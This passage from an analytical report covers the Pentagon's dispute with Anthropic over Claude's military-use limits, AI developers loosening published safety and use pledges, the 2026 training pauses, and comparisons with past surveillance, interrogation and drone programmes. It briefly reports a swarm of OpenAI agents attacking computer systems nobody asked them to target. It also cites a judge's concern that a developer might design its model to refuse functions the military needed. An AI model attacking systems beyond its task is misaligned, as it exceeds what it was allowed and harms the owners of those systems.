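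The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon more latitude. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September the majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it wouldn't perform functions the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

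Katsas's concern has some basis, because a developer's training affects what a model refuses to do. But the Pentagon tests each version of Claude and decides when to install it. Lin also thought officials who truly feared sabotage wouldn't have kept negotiating with Anthropic. That inference is reasonable but not certain, since officials might have believed a deal would remove the company's motive for sabotage.

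The judges disagreed about the Constitution as well as two statutes. The D.C. majority found that the Hegseth designation it reviewed was constitutional, while Lin found that the closely related measures she reviewed were not. The D.C. Circuit didn't overturn Lin's ruling, because appeals from her court go to the Ninth Circuit, which had paused an appeal over her March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Neither court decided whether the government may use AI to analyse purchased data in bulk, or whether a supplier may forbid that use.

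The September decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. According to heise's *Anthropic vs. Pentagon*, other agencies could eventually impose similar measures under the 2018 act, but only after coordination within the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

### How much dependence mattered

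Dependence on Claude doesn't explain the "any lawful use" demand very well. Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, including those with companies the Pentagon barely relied on. The court record also doesn't describe any military operation that either of Anthropic's limits had blocked. In the tax office, the promise became hard to keep because it slowed necessary work, whereas Pentagon officials objected to what the limits might someday prevent, or to the idea that a supplier could set them at all.

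Dependence better explains why the dispute became so bitter. Claude was then the only large language model successfully deployed on the classified networks, according to the commentator thezvi in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, but none of them could take over immediately. That is probably why the government gave itself six months to stop using a product it called a security risk. According to Loyola University Chicago's *The Government’s Block of Anthropic and the Future of AI Procurement*, officials argued that as AI became more embedded in national security, the government could not depend on a vendor that reserved the right to refuse.

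Because the supplier had set these limits, the Pentagon's dependence gave Anthropic some power, at least for a while. The Pentagon responded by finding alternatives, which was easier because several capable developers were competing for the work. It had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September. Vincent reported that in September the Pentagon was preparing to finish moving its classified AI work to other models by October, a little behind schedule.

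Anthropic kept its two limits, although it estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. In the autumn of 2025, it had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions on the Pentagon. Commercial pressure may have contributed to that decision, but Anthropic may also have thought those restrictions unnecessary.

Much of the military's classified AI work now runs on models whose developers accepted terms allowing "any lawful" use. The limits on that work have probably loosened, but how much depends partly on the redacted clauses in OpenAI's contract. As with Project Maven in 2018, one company's refusal changed who supplied the technology more than what the military could do with it.

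The Pentagon's move to other suppliers doesn't show that the government could do without Anthropic altogether. On 27 February Trump wrote of the company's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it". In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos around that time.

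## How AI developers have rewritten their own limits

In the same week of February 2026 that Anthropic refused to drop its two limits on military use, it dropped a promise it had made in 2023 to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. A promise to stop training is a bigger threat to a developer's business than a ban on one military use, because it puts at risk the product that all its customers pay for, not just sales to some of them.

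### What a promise to stop costs

A young AI company can fairly easily promise to stop development because it has few customers and its investors expect losses. Once its models sell, it rents more computing power to serve customers and train the next model. It signs long contracts to get that power at a lower price and counts on future sales to pay for them. Those sales depend on the next model being at least as good as its rivals'.

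In a securities filing on 2 November 2026, before it first sold shares to the public, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the quarter ending in September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive computing power bought under short-term contracts. It had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70 billion was due within 12 months (AP, 2026, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*).

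Four quarters at $17 billion would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than those payments, so Anthropic needs to keep growing. Mills (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that its customers can cut their usage quickly, but some of its computing contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand. A missed payment could also trigger defaults on other agreements and endanger the company's access to computing power.

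A pause in training wouldn't cause any of this immediately, because Anthropic could keep selling its existing models. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what it owes over the next year. A pause of a few weeks therefore looks affordable, but an open-ended one could ruin the company if rivals released better models and customers left.

Anthropic also depends on Claude for its own work. Its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of its research, including safety research, according to its prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A rule that kept staff from using a new model would slow both their safety work and their other work, unless it made an exception.

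In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Companies have legal reasons to list every danger in a prospectus, so Anthropic may have overstated this danger. The computing payments are firmer evidence of dependence because Anthropic has already agreed to make them.

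### Three changes of wording

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each loosened a published limit since the start of 2024.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 10 January 2024 | Customers may not use its models for "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | Customers may not use its services to harm people, for example by developing or using weapons |
| Google, 4 February 2025 | Google will not pursue AI for weapons, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No list of excluded uses; Google promises human oversight and due diligence in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |
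| Anthropic, 24 February 2026 | Anthropic will pause training if its safeguards fall behind its models | Anthropic ties any delay to having a significant lead over rivals, and recommends stricter measures for the whole industry |

In each case the company changed the text, so anyone who had kept an earlier copy could see the difference. Whether the change was justified depends on whether the company announced it, argued for it, and got approval from someone entitled to give it.

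OpenAI said it had rewritten its policy to make it clearer, but didn't mention that it had removed the ban on military use. The Intercept reported the removal two days later. A spokesperson then said that OpenAI wanted broad principles that were easy to remember, and that some national security work fitted its mission. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, said the following week that many people had thought the old ban ruled out uses the company considered worthwhile. One example was a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI had joined the project in 2023, while the ban was still in force.

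OpenAI was entitled to change its policy, but it did not announce the most important change and gave its main reasons only after a journalist noticed it. The reasons are sensible, since a ban on all military use would also exclude software for an army hospital, but OpenAI could have kept the ban and listed exceptions. Instead, it replaced a ban on military use, which is easy to recognise, with a rule that requires a judgement about harm. Software that schedules an air force's fuel deliveries, for example, is plainly military, but people can disagree about whether it harms anyone.

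Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the company's new AI principles in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments to support national security. The post didn't mention that Google had deleted its list of excluded uses, which reporters pointed out the same day.

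The argument may justify building weapons for democracies, but it doesn't explain why Google had to drop a pledge that ruled out only surveillance violating international norms. Financial dependence explains little here, because Google earned most of its money from advertising and could have done without military sales. The old pledges had also constrained Google less than they seemed to. They were in force in 2021, when it accepted the Nimbus contract, which reportedly barred it from restricting how Israel used its services.

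Of the three companies, Anthropic came closest to meeting the whole test. It published the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while competitors pressed ahead. In the policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. This argument had a precedent in the 2023 version, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing ahead recklessly. In 2026, ordinary commercial competition became a sufficient reason to loosen them.

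The policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Time reported that the board had approved this one. The public, whom the promise was supposed to protect, had no say. The trust gives the approval some weight, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the trustees can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. But the founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters that go to shareholders, and Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

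Dependence fits this change better than the other two. The promise to pause could have stopped the work that Anthropic's future revenue depended on, and Kaplan's reason was essentially the fear of falling behind. That doesn't prove Anthropic made the change for money, since someone with no shares in the company could also believe that pausing alone would do no good.

### The pauses of autumn 2026

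Later in 2026 the developers began to move the other way. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace across the industry. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday.

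They gave up nothing by endorsing a slower pace. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so, but he wasn't asking anyone to halt training. The only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for its rivals was to give a team of outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. Common limits on the rate of progress would need agreement across the industry and some help from governments.

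On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, and to protect its weights, the files a thief would need to run it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it paused the general release of new frontier models.

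Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than the company then had. The old policy would have required a pause under nearly the same condition. Anthropic had dropped that promise to pause in February, then did something similar voluntarily in November. Because the November delay was voluntary, Anthropic could choose when to start it and how long it should last, and could have decided against it.

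*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The pause probably has a much smaller effect on the technology. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) notes that Anthropic didn't stop its other research, so the January run can presumably use whatever its staff learn in the meantime. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay. The estimate also doesn't measure the main benefits Anthropic was hoping for, which were better security and alignment.

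Anthropic's other measure may slow progress more. As an experiment, after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research into making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic continued this throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

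### The dispute over acting alone

Critics don't think these steps make up for the promise Anthropic dropped. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It says the company has used its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl signed the statement, as did people who want AI development to go faster.

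Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the centre's evidence includes the February change. "Quietly" is a poor description of that change, since Anthropic published it and an executive defended it in a national magazine. The complaint about reputation is stronger. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. Anyone who took a job there because of the promise to pause relied on something the company could later withdraw. Withdrawing it openly is more honest than breaking it secretly, but it doesn't restore what those people relied on.

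Anthropic replies that a careful developer that stops alone falls behind less careful ones. Amodei considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

Some of his critics accept part of this argument. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. But he wants developers to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that they are serious. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop.

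The trouble with the argument about rivals is that every developer can use it, however dangerous the work becomes. OpenAI and Anthropic can point to each other, and both can point to China. The argument is also convenient for a company that is doing well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

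Amodei also believes in a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy good practices to avoid losing staff and customers. If he is right, a pause by one company would put pressure on the others, so acting alone can achieve more than the case for dropping the promise assumed. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that rivals also copy Anthropic's speed. The 14-day wait is a small test of this disagreement, since outsiders can see whether OpenAI and Google announce their own waiting periods.

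## What halts or reverses erosion, and whether dependence explains it

Limits can tighten while dependence grows. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, but in November it delayed training a new model, even though it depended on new models at least as much by then. Governments have also given up powers that officials once called essential. The CIA stopped using brutal interrogation methods, and the NSA stopped collecting phone records in bulk, while drone strikes and Section 702 surveillance continued. If dependence matters, it should help explain why some of these programmes ended and others didn't.

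### The ratchet and its critics

The economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known case that emergency powers outlast emergencies in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In a passage that Reason quotes, he wrote that government shrank after each major crisis but "remained larger than it would have been had the precrisis rate of growth persisted". He was comparing government's size with its earlier growth trend rather than its earlier size. For example, an agency with 100 staff that grows by 2% a year would have about 122 after ten years. If a crisis pushes it to 200 and it has settled at 130 by then, the crisis accounts for about eight of the 30 extra jobs.

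Higgs accepts that governments reverse much of their wartime growth. In his Econlib encyclopedia entry, he argues that the rest survives in statutes, court rulings and public attitudes. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Wartime growth can also survive through people. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he points to the ambitious Americans who served in government during that war and kept a taste for power when they returned to their law offices.

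In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the legal scholars Posner and Vermeule object that the theory "lacks a mechanism" that lets powers rise and stops them from falling. They also think it rests on implausible assumptions about the people who agree to emergency powers, since legislators who expected a power to last forever could refuse to grant it or insist on an expiry date. Posner and Vermeule suggest that long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of presidential power better than repeated crises do. They add that individual rights have grown too, which a theory of ever-growing state power tends to leave out.

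Higgs's own figures give the long-term explanation some support. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, yet its government spending rose from about 10% of national output in 1913 to 64% in 1996, the highest of the 17 rich countries he discusses. The United States fought in both wars, and its spending rose from 7.5% to 32%.

However, spending may be the wrong measure. O'Reilly and Powell (2015), in *War and the growth of government*, studied all wars from 1965 to 2010 and found that the wars permanently widened the scope of regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government. This fits Higgs's complaint that economists test his idea only on budgets. But counting more kinds of growth also makes it easier to find one that lasted.

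*The Fiscal Legacy of War* (Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano, 2025) found a ratchet in American welfare payments and other federal transfers. In years of good economic growth, a one-point cut in defence spending's share of GDP went with a rise of about 0.2 points in the share going to transfers, while a one-point increase in defence went with a fall of only about 0.03 points. A military build-up followed by an equal cut would therefore leave transfers higher than before. But once the researchers allowed for booms and slumps, the effect appeared only if they left out most of the Great Depression. The finding is also weak evidence about whether a government will give up a power to spy or kill.

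### When a minority can keep a power alive

A voting rule can provide the mechanism that Posner and Vermeule couldn't find. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let simple majorities in both houses of Congress end an emergency that a president had declared. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down such votes, which bypass the president. A president can now veto a decision by Congress to end an emergency. Weitzman (2021) argues that this change undermined the act.

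Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override a veto, so 34 of the 100 senators can keep an emergency in force. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Donald Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. According to the Cato Institute, senators in the 1970s were appalled to find four emergencies in force at once, but by 2022 there were at least 40, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Many mainly support economic sanctions, so the count exaggerates how far emergency rule has spread.

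A sunset clause favors a power's opponents because its supporters have to win a vote to keep it. WYSU (2026) reports that Republican defections defeated both a five-year and an 18-month renewal of Section 702 in April 2026. Trump's choice of Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies later turned many Democrats against renewal.

Collection no longer stops as soon as the law expires. According to the Brennan Center, when Yahoo refused to obey an order during the 2008 lapse, the FISA Court made it comply, and Congress then strengthened the rule that protects existing orders.

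These rules explain how a power can persist, but not why officials want to keep it. Mark Tushnet, a legal scholar quoted in Posner and Vermeule (2004), suggested that emergencies "alter the constraints under which decisionmakers operate". The attacks of September 2001 fit that description. Government lawyers had worked out a narrower reading of the assassination ban in the 1980s, and the attacks removed most of the opposition to using it.

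### Rival explanations

Dependence would lead officials to keep the programmes they can't easily replace and give up those they can. At least five other factors could explain the same history.

- Continuing threat: officials keep a power for as long as the danger lasts. This can't explain the differences between the four programmes, because all of them began as responses to al-Qaeda and ran during many of the same years.
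- Change of president: a new leader brings new rules. Barack Obama banned the CIA's interrogation methods two days after taking office, but he kept the other three programmes.
- Deliberate policy: officials judge each programme on its merits, whatever they have come to rely on. This is hard to separate from dependence, because people usually value the tools they rely on.
- New legal authority: a programme lasts if Congress or the courts give it a firm basis.
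- Learning: people relax a limit because the harm they feared doesn't happen. The fall in civilian deaths per strike in Pakistan fits this, but Section 702 survived even after investigators found widespread misuse.

### Interrogation and targeted killing

In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. The CIA then used methods such as waterboarding, which simulates drowning, and sleep deprivation for up to 180 hours. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2014 that the agency had held at least 119 people and used its harsh methods on at least 39 of them.

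The government retreated in stages. In April 2004 the press published photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a military prison in Iraq. The 2002 opinion leaked in June, and Jack Goldsmith, who had also found flaws in the surveillance opinions, withdrew it. In December 2005 Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment and restricted military interrogators to the methods in the Army Field Manual. Six months later the Supreme Court ruled that the Geneva Conventions' minimum standards applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda.

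President George W. Bush acknowledged the CIA's secret prisons in September 2006 and moved their remaining prisoners to Guantánamo Bay, but he defended the programme. The agency last used its harsh interrogation methods in November 2007. In March 2008 Bush vetoed a bill that would have limited the CIA to the methods in the Army manual. Obama imposed that limit by executive order in January 2009, and Congress made it law in 2015.

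The practice had therefore mostly ended while a president who supported it was still in office. The Senate committee concluded that it had "effectively ended by 2006" because of press leaks, legal worries and declining cooperation from other countries. The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report and most of its Republicans rejected it, but the point about cooperation is plausible regardless, because the CIA couldn't run secret prisons abroad unless other governments agreed to host them.

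CIA leaders defended both harsh interrogation and targeted killing, so perceived usefulness doesn't explain why the first ended and the second continued. The agency disputed the committee's finding that the harsh methods hadn't been an effective way to get information. John Brennan, by then its director, said it was "unknowable" whether the methods had caused prisoners to give the information they gave.

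The available substitutes explain more. Interrogators could return to ordinary questioning, which the FBI and the military already practised. Sending troops to arrest a militant in a remote part of Pakistan was much riskier than firing from a drone. But the interrogation and drone programmes also affected each other. The CIA took its last prisoner in 2007, and drone strikes increased sharply in 2008. If officials turned to killing partly because they had nowhere to hold prisoners, giving up CIA detention made them more dependent on drone strikes.

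Moral revulsion is an alternative explanation, though most Americans don't seem to have felt it strongly enough to condemn the programme. In a December 2014 Pew Research Center poll, 51% said the CIA's methods had been justified and 29% said they hadn't. Revulsion among a few powerful people may have mattered more. Senator John McCain, whose captors had tortured him in Vietnam, led the campaign for the 2005 restrictions and helped write the 2015 law.

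The abuse of prisoners was also more exposed than drone killings were. People around the world saw the Abu Ghraib photographs, and former prisoners could describe what had happened to them and sue. People killed by drones couldn't do either, and few reporters reached the places where they died.

The two practices differed even more clearly in law. Torture abroad was already a federal crime, and treaties banned it even in war. The laws of war allow soldiers to kill enemy fighters, and the ban on assassination was an executive order that did not define the term. An interrogator therefore had more reason to fear prosecution than a drone operator did. Law and exposure probably explain the difference between the two practices better than dependence does.

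### Phone records and Section 702

The two surveillance programmes make a better comparison because they had more in common. The NSA ran both, they grew out of the same secret order, and Edward Snowden's leaks exposed them in June 2013. Exposure alone can't explain why one ended two years later and the other continued.

Differences in usefulness and in available substitutes both fit the dependence explanation. The bulk phone records had contributed little, while officials use Section 702 material every day. Without the bulk records, investigators could still ask phone companies for a particular suspect's records, but separate court orders could replace only a small part of Section 702.

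The later history of the phone records programme strengthens the case. The 2015 law replaced it with a narrower one, in which the NSA requested records from the companies with a court's approval. After repeated technical problems with the data, the NSA stopped using the new programme in early 2019, and the authority lapsed in March 2020. No hostile ruling or new leak on the scale of Snowden's forced the agency to stop, so it probably decided the programme was no longer worth the trouble. But officials can want to keep a legal power they have stopped using, and in August 2019 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, asked Congress to renew this one permanently.

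Other differences could still explain the result. The phone records covered nearly everyone in the United States, whereas Section 702 targets foreigners, who can't vote. A court had also rejected the government's reading of Section 215, which was about to expire, while Congress had written Section 702 specifically to allow the surveillance done under it.

| | Interrogation | Targeted killing | Bulk phone records | Section 702 |
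|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials defended its value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main substitute | Ordinary questioning | Raids and arrests, at greater risk | Records held by phone companies | Court orders for far fewer targets |
| Legal basis | Opinions the government withdrew | The 2001 authorisation and claims of self-defence | A reading of the law that a court rejected | A statute passed for the purpose |
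| Result | Ended | Continued | Ended | Continued |

The programmes that ended were easier to replace and had weaker legal support, so these four cases can't show which factor mattered more. The two may not be separate causes. Congress passed Section 702 after officials persuaded it that they couldn't manage without the surveillance, so dependence may have worked partly by strengthening the legal support.

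### Disputes over what a norm covers

The survival of a norm may also depend on how people challenge it, which Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2018) examine in *Things We Lost in the Fire*. People may dispute a norm's application, meaning which situations it covers and what it requires, or its validity, meaning whether it should exist at all. According to *Not completely the new normal*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think that disputes over application can strengthen a norm by making it clearer, while disputes over validity can weaken it.

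Whaling shows the difference between disputing how a ban applies and rejecting the ban. For decades Japan hunted whales under an exemption for scientific research, and other countries denied that the hunts were scientific. In 2019 Japan left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial whaling, which amounted to rejecting the ban itself.

*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on six cases, including the bans on torture and commercial whaling and the historical disputes over privateering and the slave trade. Norms tended to weaken when challengers rejected their core claims. They stayed robust when the dispute was about how to apply them, unless that dispute became permanent. In the modern cases, challengers began to reject the norm itself when they thought the international institutions behind it were unfair. In the historical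 cases, the challengers' relative power mattered.

The torture ban fits this well. Bush's lawyers denied that the CIA's methods were torture, so they never rejected the ban, and Congress and the courts eventually settled much of the argument with clearer rules. Trump came closer to challenging the ban itself when he promised in his 2016 campaign to bring back waterboarding and worse, but he didn't do so in his first term.

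The assassination ban is a harder case. Officials disputed only how it applied, calling their killings self-defence, yet it still lost much of its scope. The self-defence argument has lasted since 2001, so the condition about permanence can account for the loss. But nobody could have known in 2001 that the argument would last, so the condition is more useful for explaining past erosion than for predicting it.

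A dispute over how a norm applies can clarify the norm only if someone is able to reply, and secrecy can prevent that. Banka and Quinn draw on the political scientist Vincent Keating's list of strategies for a government that breaks a norm: it can defend its conduct as compliant, argue openly for a new norm, offer no justification, or hide what it is doing. When the government secretly decided that every phone record was "relevant", the public had no chance to reply for seven years.

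The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was largely about the validity of the company's two limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied that unelected executives should set such limits at all, rather than arguing that some planned use fell outside them. His objection resembles the complaints about unfair institutions in the modern cases. The research concerns norms between states, though, so it is only a loose guide to a contract dispute.

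### Evidence that would isolate dependence

Researchers could distinguish dependence from other explanations by comparing similar agencies that adopted the same tool at different times. If each agency loosened its limits a few years after its own adoption, a national event such as an attack or an election would be an unlikely cause. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for drones, surveillance or military AI. Researchers could make it for the Maven Smart System, which spread unevenly across American commands, if the Pentagon published each command's rules for checking targets.

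The sudden loss of a supplier would also help test whether dependence explains erosion, because the tool disappears while the threat and the leaders stay the same. The CIA's loss of host countries for its prisons is one example, but legal pressure was rising at the same time. Unit 8200 moved its recordings off Azure and the Pentagon replaced Claude too quickly for anyone to see whether either would have returned to older, stricter ways of working.

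In other cases, rules changed after use had grown but before the leadership changed. The Obama administration widened its legal position on al-Shabaab after the military had already begun striking the group's ordinary fighters. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause while its sales were growing fast and the chief executive who had made the promise was still in charge. But sales were even higher when he approved the delay in November.

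The best evidence is still from summer 2007, when Congress dropped the rule that a court must judge each surveillance target. The president hadn't changed, and Democrats had taken control of Congress that January, which should have made a looser rule harder to pass. But American intelligence agencies publicly warned in July of a heightened threat from al-Qaeda, which may have persuaded members more than the agencies' complaints about their workload did.

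Section 702 could soon provide a cleaner test. If Congress hasn't restored it by March 2027, the agencies will lose most of their targets at once, probably under the same president and facing much the same threats. If they manage with individual court orders, they needed the programme less than they said. If Trump authorises a replacement by executive order, dependence will look like a better explanation, though a president who simply wanted the power might do the same.

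## Early signs that limits on AI use are shifting

Early warning that a limit is in danger comes from watching things such as who interprets the rule, who can approve exceptions, and what happens to people who object. Counting breaches is a poor way to get that warning. The imaginary tax office still had a perfect record a year before its limit failed.

### Eight indicators

The drone, surveillance and contract cases suggest eight signs to watch for. Each can have an innocent cause, so none proves erosion by itself.

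| Indicator | Measure | Data source | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefined terms | Changes in the meaning of the words that set the limit, such as "imminent" | Dated copies of policies, guidance and court opinions | Someone clarifies a word without changing which uses it covers |
| Growing exceptions | Number of exceptions and waivers, and the share that officials renew | Waiver lists, contract amendments | A new reporting rule reveals old exceptions |
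| Approval at lower ranks | The most junior person who can approve a use | Approval procedures, inspectors' reports | Routine cases move down while hard ones stay at the top |
| More use, less yield | Uses per year, and the share that produce a result | Agency statistics | Staff resume work they had wrongly avoided |
| New users or purposes | Teams, customers or tasks missing from the original approval | Inventories, budgets, contracts | A legislature openly approves the addition |
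| Reduced or recounted reporting | Figures that disappear, arrive late or change definition | Successive editions of the same report | A better method removes double counting |
| No tested fallback | Time since staff last did the work without the tool, and how well they did it | Exercise and outage records | A rival product could replace the tool quickly |
| Excluded or punished objectors | Dismissals, transfers and resignations among people who question uses | Court filings, press reports, staff letters | The objector really did break a rule |

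A yearly check of AI use should compare current use with the rules and practice that applied when the organisation adopted the tool. NASA's engineers compared each damaged seal with the damage they had most recently accepted, and a check that compares each year only with the previous one could go wrong in the same way.

Some changes would leave no measurable sign. In *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles*, Bate and Lloyd (2026) describe a manager who uses AI to draft performance feedback and so avoids a hard conversation. Nobody breaks a rule, but it becomes harder to tell whose judgement the feedback expresses. Bate and Lloyd recommend regular reviews of how staff understand words like "fairness" and "accountability" in decisions that AI has shaped. They offer no data, but they are probably right that an organisation could keep the phrase "reviewed by a manager" while managers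 did much less reviewing.

### When the signs appeared in the earlier cases

The table below gives an early, clear example of each sign in the drone and surveillance programmes and shows whether someone without a security clearance could have seen it at the time.

| Indicator | Drone strikes | Visible? | Surveillance | Visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefined terms | 2001: officials narrow "assassination" | Partly: a 2002 strategy document widened "imminent" | 2006: every phone record becomes "relevant" | No, until 2013 |
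| Growing exceptions | By 2016: strikes in Somalia to defend partner forces | Yes | 2001: Bush begins renewing a secret order about every 45 days | No, until 2005 |
| Approval at lower ranks | 2001: the CIA's director can add names to the target list | No | 2007: choice of individual targets passes from a court to the government | Yes |
| More use, less yield | 2008: strikes multiply, some on little-known targets | Partly, from press counts | 2021: the FBI makes about 3 million searches for Americans | Partly: the volume, a year later |
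| New users or purposes | By 2010: strikes on people whose names operators don't know | Partly, from leaks | 2007: foreign intelligence of any kind | Yes |
| Reduced or recounted reporting | 2019: Trump ends a yearly public count of deaths from strikes | Yes | 2024: the FBI leaves some searches out of its count | No, until 2025 |
| No tested fallback | 2007: the CIA takes its last prisoner | No | 2007: officials say they can't cope with individual court orders | Yes |
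| Excluded or punished objectors | After 2001: the White House overrules CIA dissenters | No | 2004: Bush renews his programme without the Justice Department's approval | No |

An outsider could clearly have seen five of these 16 signs when they appeared, and part of another four. Even five overstates how visible erosion was, because the three visible surveillance signs all come from 2007, when Congress was openly revising the law. Public indicators therefore seem better at detecting open revision than erosion, although they are less needed for open revision because people can usually learn of it from the news.

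Even inspectors, judges and government lawyers, who could have seen far more, can find out late. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers discovered that the FBI had a filter tool for reading foreign targets' messages. According to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, agents could pick someone from a list of people in contact with a target and read that person's messages. The FBI didn't regard these as searches, so it didn't count them and probably skipped the written reasons and approvals that the 2024 law required.

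The lawyers took several months to decide whether the word "query" covered what the tool did, and the FBI switched it off in early 2025. The FISA Court described the problem in an opinion that March, but the public could not read it until September, more than a year after the problem was discovered. EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) had given the public an earlier hint of trouble. It summarised an inspector general's finding that FBI and Justice Department lawyers often disagreed over basic definitions in the surveillance law.

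The problem may have continued. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing that argues for a warrant rule, cites press reports of a still-classified court opinion from March 2026. The court reportedly found that the FBI had kept using a similar tool and that the NSA and CIA had such tools too. It told the agencies to "re-engineer" the tools, according to government talking points that The American Prospect (2026) quotes from the New York Times.

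The Congressional Research Service notes that two senior senators asked the government to publish the opinion within 15 days, but the government hadn't done so by 22 June. Delays of several months are normal, so this one could have been routine. But the opinion was more than seven months old when Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the government of breaking the law to hide it, whereas the 2025 opinion had taken less than six months to appear.

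### A worked example: the FBI's searches

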